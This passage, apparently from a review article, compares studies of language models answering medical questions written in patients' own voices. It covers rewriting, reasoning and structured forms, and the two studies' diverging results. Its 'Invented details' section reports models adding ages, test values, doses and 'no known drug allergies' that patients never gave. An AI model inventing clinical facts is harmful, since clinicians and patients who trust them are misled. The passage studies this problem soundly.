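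However, they count any change between right and wrong, while the gap measures only the net loss of accuracy in the patient voices. A model can therefore become more consistent and still lose as much accuracy in those voices. The twelve-model study shows signs of this. Its two largest models, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small 24B, gave the most consistent answers across voices, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.64, but Mistral Small's gap was above average. Choudhury and Saha don't report accuracy for each voice, so readers can't check whether the gap shrank in their models.

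### What the remedies reveal

Presenting the facts of a case differently can show why a model gets it wrong. A better presentation should help a lot if the model has the medical knowledge but fails to extract the facts from the patient's story, and not much if it lacks that knowledge.

Singh and colleagues tried several remedies on all twelve models. Their averages leave out OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model that could not reliably produce the intermediate texts some remedies require, so the starting figures below differ slightly from those above.

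| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewriting as a clinical vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fixed data form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Fixed data form plus the patient's story | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
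| Fixed data form with extra reasoning and tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in every voice, but most of the gap remained. The instruction to ignore the patient's voice narrowed the gap by 14%, but only because the models did worse with the clinical voice. This may be partly because the instruction begins "Ignore how the patient describes their symptoms", which could easily lead a model to give the symptoms themselves less weight. Reasoning and the instruction together narrowed the gap by 22%.

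Choudhury and Saha used a more careful instruction, which told the models to ignore writing style and background "unless clinically relevant". It did not significantly change accuracy for any of their three models. The share of style-sensitive cases rose from 36.7% to 43.0% for the smallest model and barely changed for the largest. Two wordings are too few to show that no instruction can work, but neither result is encouraging.

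Rewriting takes two steps. The model first turns the patient's account into a third-person vignette, with instructions to keep every symptom, number and past illness and to drop money troubles, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. A fresh prompt then gives the same model only that vignette, the original exam question and the four options. In the earlier example of the office cleaner, the description of a belt pulled tight round the chest would become something like "two days of exertional chest tightness relieved by rest".

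This halved the gap. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points for the patient voices and fell by 1.2 points for the clinical voice. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, with its gap falling from 13.1 points to 3.7, while Ministral 8B became less accurate overall. In the dementia case, the number of models that chose the right answer rose from two to eight for the cultural voice and from two to five for the voice expressing money worries.

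The gap between the clinical and patient voices is a poor measure of how much a remedy helps patients. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for the patient voices as much as rewriting did, to 58.6%, and left a larger gap only because it also helped the clinical voice. The fixed data form with extra reasoning and tools left the smallest gap, but it made every model less accurate than a direct answer. Ranking the methods by gap would therefore favor the one that serves patients worst. Reasoning over a rewritten case might combine the benefits of both methods, but the researchers did not test this.

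### Where the error arises

Singh and colleagues argue that the models fail because they misread patients, not because they lack medical knowledge. A model that misses a diagnosis in the patient's own words often finds it after rewriting the case itself. Rewriting corrected 57% of the errors that models made when a case was told in a patient voice but not when it was told in the clinical voice.

That figure overstates how much rewriting helps, because unstable answers change whenever the input changes, and some will change to the right one. The fixed data form recovered 43% of the same answers even though it lowered accuracy overall. Rewriting also turned 20% of the correct answers for the patient voices into wrong ones. The net gain of 3.9 points is better evidence, because reshuffling the answers would not produce it.

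Part of the gain from rewriting comes from a clearer question. When the model answers directly, it receives the patient's version of the question, which may be as vague as "What's going on with me?". After rewriting, it receives the exam's wording. In the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained that wording, rewriting still narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

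The fixed data form, which has labelled fields for items such as age, symptoms and test results, closed the gap by almost the same amount as the rewrite. But the rewrite was 7.1 points more accurate, and more accurate in all eleven models, probably because the form lost more of the case. The form had no field for home remedies or for things the patient had been exposed to. By a judge model's count, it kept 72% to 80% of the facts, depending on the voice, while the rewrites kept 81% to 96%. The comparison therefore applies only to this particular form, and one with more fields might do better.

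The models were more accurate for every voice when they saw the patient's story as well as the completed form than when they saw the form alone, probably because the story contains facts that the form left out. But accuracy rose more for the clinical voice than for the patient voices, so the gap widened from 4.9 to 6.5 points. In the 84 pasted cases, too, a plain statement of the case did not bring the patient's version level with the clinical one. The manner of a story may still influence these models' answers once the story is in the prompt, which would also help explain why telling them to ignore the manner had so little effect.

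Rewriting leaves about half of the gap, and facts lost in the rewrites may account for much of what remains. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from the clinical voice, but only 84% from the voice with money worries and 81% from the cultural one. In a sample of 100 questions, the remaining penalty disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the facts each rewrite had lost. But the penalty in that sample was only 2.0 points before the adjustment, so there was little to explain.

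Rewriting might help because it clarifies the case or because it produces text like the material on which the models already do well. It restores the style of an exam question, and the models have probably seen many of those in training. It also shortens the patient versions to about 170 words on average. It is therefore too early to conclude that the models' only difficulty is in understanding the patient's account.

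### Invented details

The rewrites also contain details that the patients never gave. Among rewrites of the patient voices, 34% gave a numeric age when the account did not, and half of those ages were wrong by about eight years or more. For the money-worries voice, 29% of rewrites included a vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the account, as did 19% for the cultural voice. Models also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", which could be dangerous if a clinician believed them.

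About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question. Some matches are probably coincidences, since a normal temperature is easy to guess. The researchers think the models sometimes recalled the textbook case, which would mean the rewrite contained information that the patient version lacked. Rewriting still narrowed the gap by 3.4 points on questions from MedQA's test set, compared with 5.4 points on those from the training set.

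In the audited sample, each relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point, and rewrites of the patient voices contained about three such additions on average. The share of rewrites with an invented measurement or dose ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B, so a clinic could avoid much of the problem by choosing its rewriting model carefully. Singh and colleagues sensibly recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to include only values that appear in them.

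### Neutral rewriting of real messages

If rewriting helps with exam cases, a chatbot could rewrite every message before answering it. Li and colleagues tested something close to this on 2,697 real messages from HealthCareMagic. They had five models reply to the original messages and to short, neutral summaries of them, then scored and compared the lists of diagnoses in the replies.

| | Diagnoses listed | Share that is plausible | Likely conditions covered | Dangerous conditions covered |
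|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, original | 4.5 | 84.4% | 64.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, neutral | 3.8 | 86.6% | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, original | 7.5 | 78.1% | 74.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, neutral | 3.4 | 87.9% | 50.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 4.6 | 82.6% | 67.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral | 3.6 | 84.2% | 54.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, original | 4.6 | 84.1% | 65.5% | 33.3% |
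| DeepSeek-Reasoner, neutral | 3.5 | 86.5% | 50.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original | 4.7 | 80.9% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, neutral | 3.6 | 82.9% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| Physicians, original | 2.2 | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% |

After neutral rewriting, every model's lists of diagnoses were shorter and more plausible but less complete. An estimated three quarters or so of the lost diagnoses were plausible, based on multiplying the length of each list by its plausible share. GPT-5-mini, which gave the longest lists for the original messages, lost the most.

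Replies to the neutral versions also expressed uncertainty much less often. Between 59% and 95% of replies to the original messages stated that the diagnosis was uncertain or needed more information, compared with 14% to 23% of replies to the neutral versions. This is worrying because the rewriting had not supplied any of the missing information. Li and colleagues describe the models' behaviour after rewriting as more cautious, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

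The researchers don't consider either version better overall, and they note that the shorter lists are closer to those of the physicians who answered the same messages. Those physicians named about two conditions each and covered only 16.7% of the dangerous ones. A doctor who leaves a heart attack off a list may have judged it too unlikely to mention. The reference lists also come from language models, so they may favour the long lists that such models tend to write. Low coverage therefore doesn't prove that the advice was bad. But for a patient with new chest tightness, a reply that omits a heart attack is worse than one that includes shingles.

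How many dangerous conditions a model covers depends heavily on how many diagnoses it lists. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.1-mini to consider dangerous conditions, it covered more of them in the neutral versions, but its average list grew from 3.8 to 8.4 diagnoses. They judged that too long to be useful and dropped the instruction.

### Why the two results differ

Rewriting raised accuracy in one study and lowered coverage in the other, partly because the studies score answers differently. A multiple-choice exam gives credit only for the single best answer, not for also naming a dangerous alternative. Suppose rewriting leads a model to concentrate on angina for the patient with the tight chest. Its score rises if angina is the correct option, but falls if the evaluator wants a list that also includes a heart attack and a clot in the lung. Both results could come from the same tendency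 to commit to the leading diagnosis when the text looks like an exam question.

The rewriting also changed the question, with opposite effects in the two studies. In Singh and colleagues' study, it restored the exam's wording, which made the task clearer. In Li and colleagues' study, it replaced whatever the patient had asked with a request for the single most likely diagnosis, which encourages a short list. Removing only the mixture of requests from the messages changed the lists, but so did removing only the tone, so the changed question probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

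The exam cases also differ from real patient messages. They began as complete clinical vignettes that a model had retold as patients' stories, and rewriting could largely undo that. If a real patient left out how long the pain lasts, rewriting can't restore it, and a tidy summary makes the gap less obvious. The emotional and personal details in a real message may also prompt a model to be careful. Removing them could take away a useful signal, or a distraction that had led the model to list too much.

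The two studies also tested different models. The exam study used open models of up to 24 billion parameters, while four of the five models in the other study were commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A more capable model may already interpret the patient's story correctly and so benefit less from a rewrite. This is a guess, because neither study tested the other's models.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving the same models the original and rewritten versions of each real message and asking both "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and "What could this be, including anything dangerous?" Suppose a model mentioned a heart attack for the original message but not for the rewritten one. If this happened only when the model was asked for one diagnosis, the question would be the cause. If it also happened when the model was asked for dangerous conditions, the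 rewriting would have removed something the model had used.
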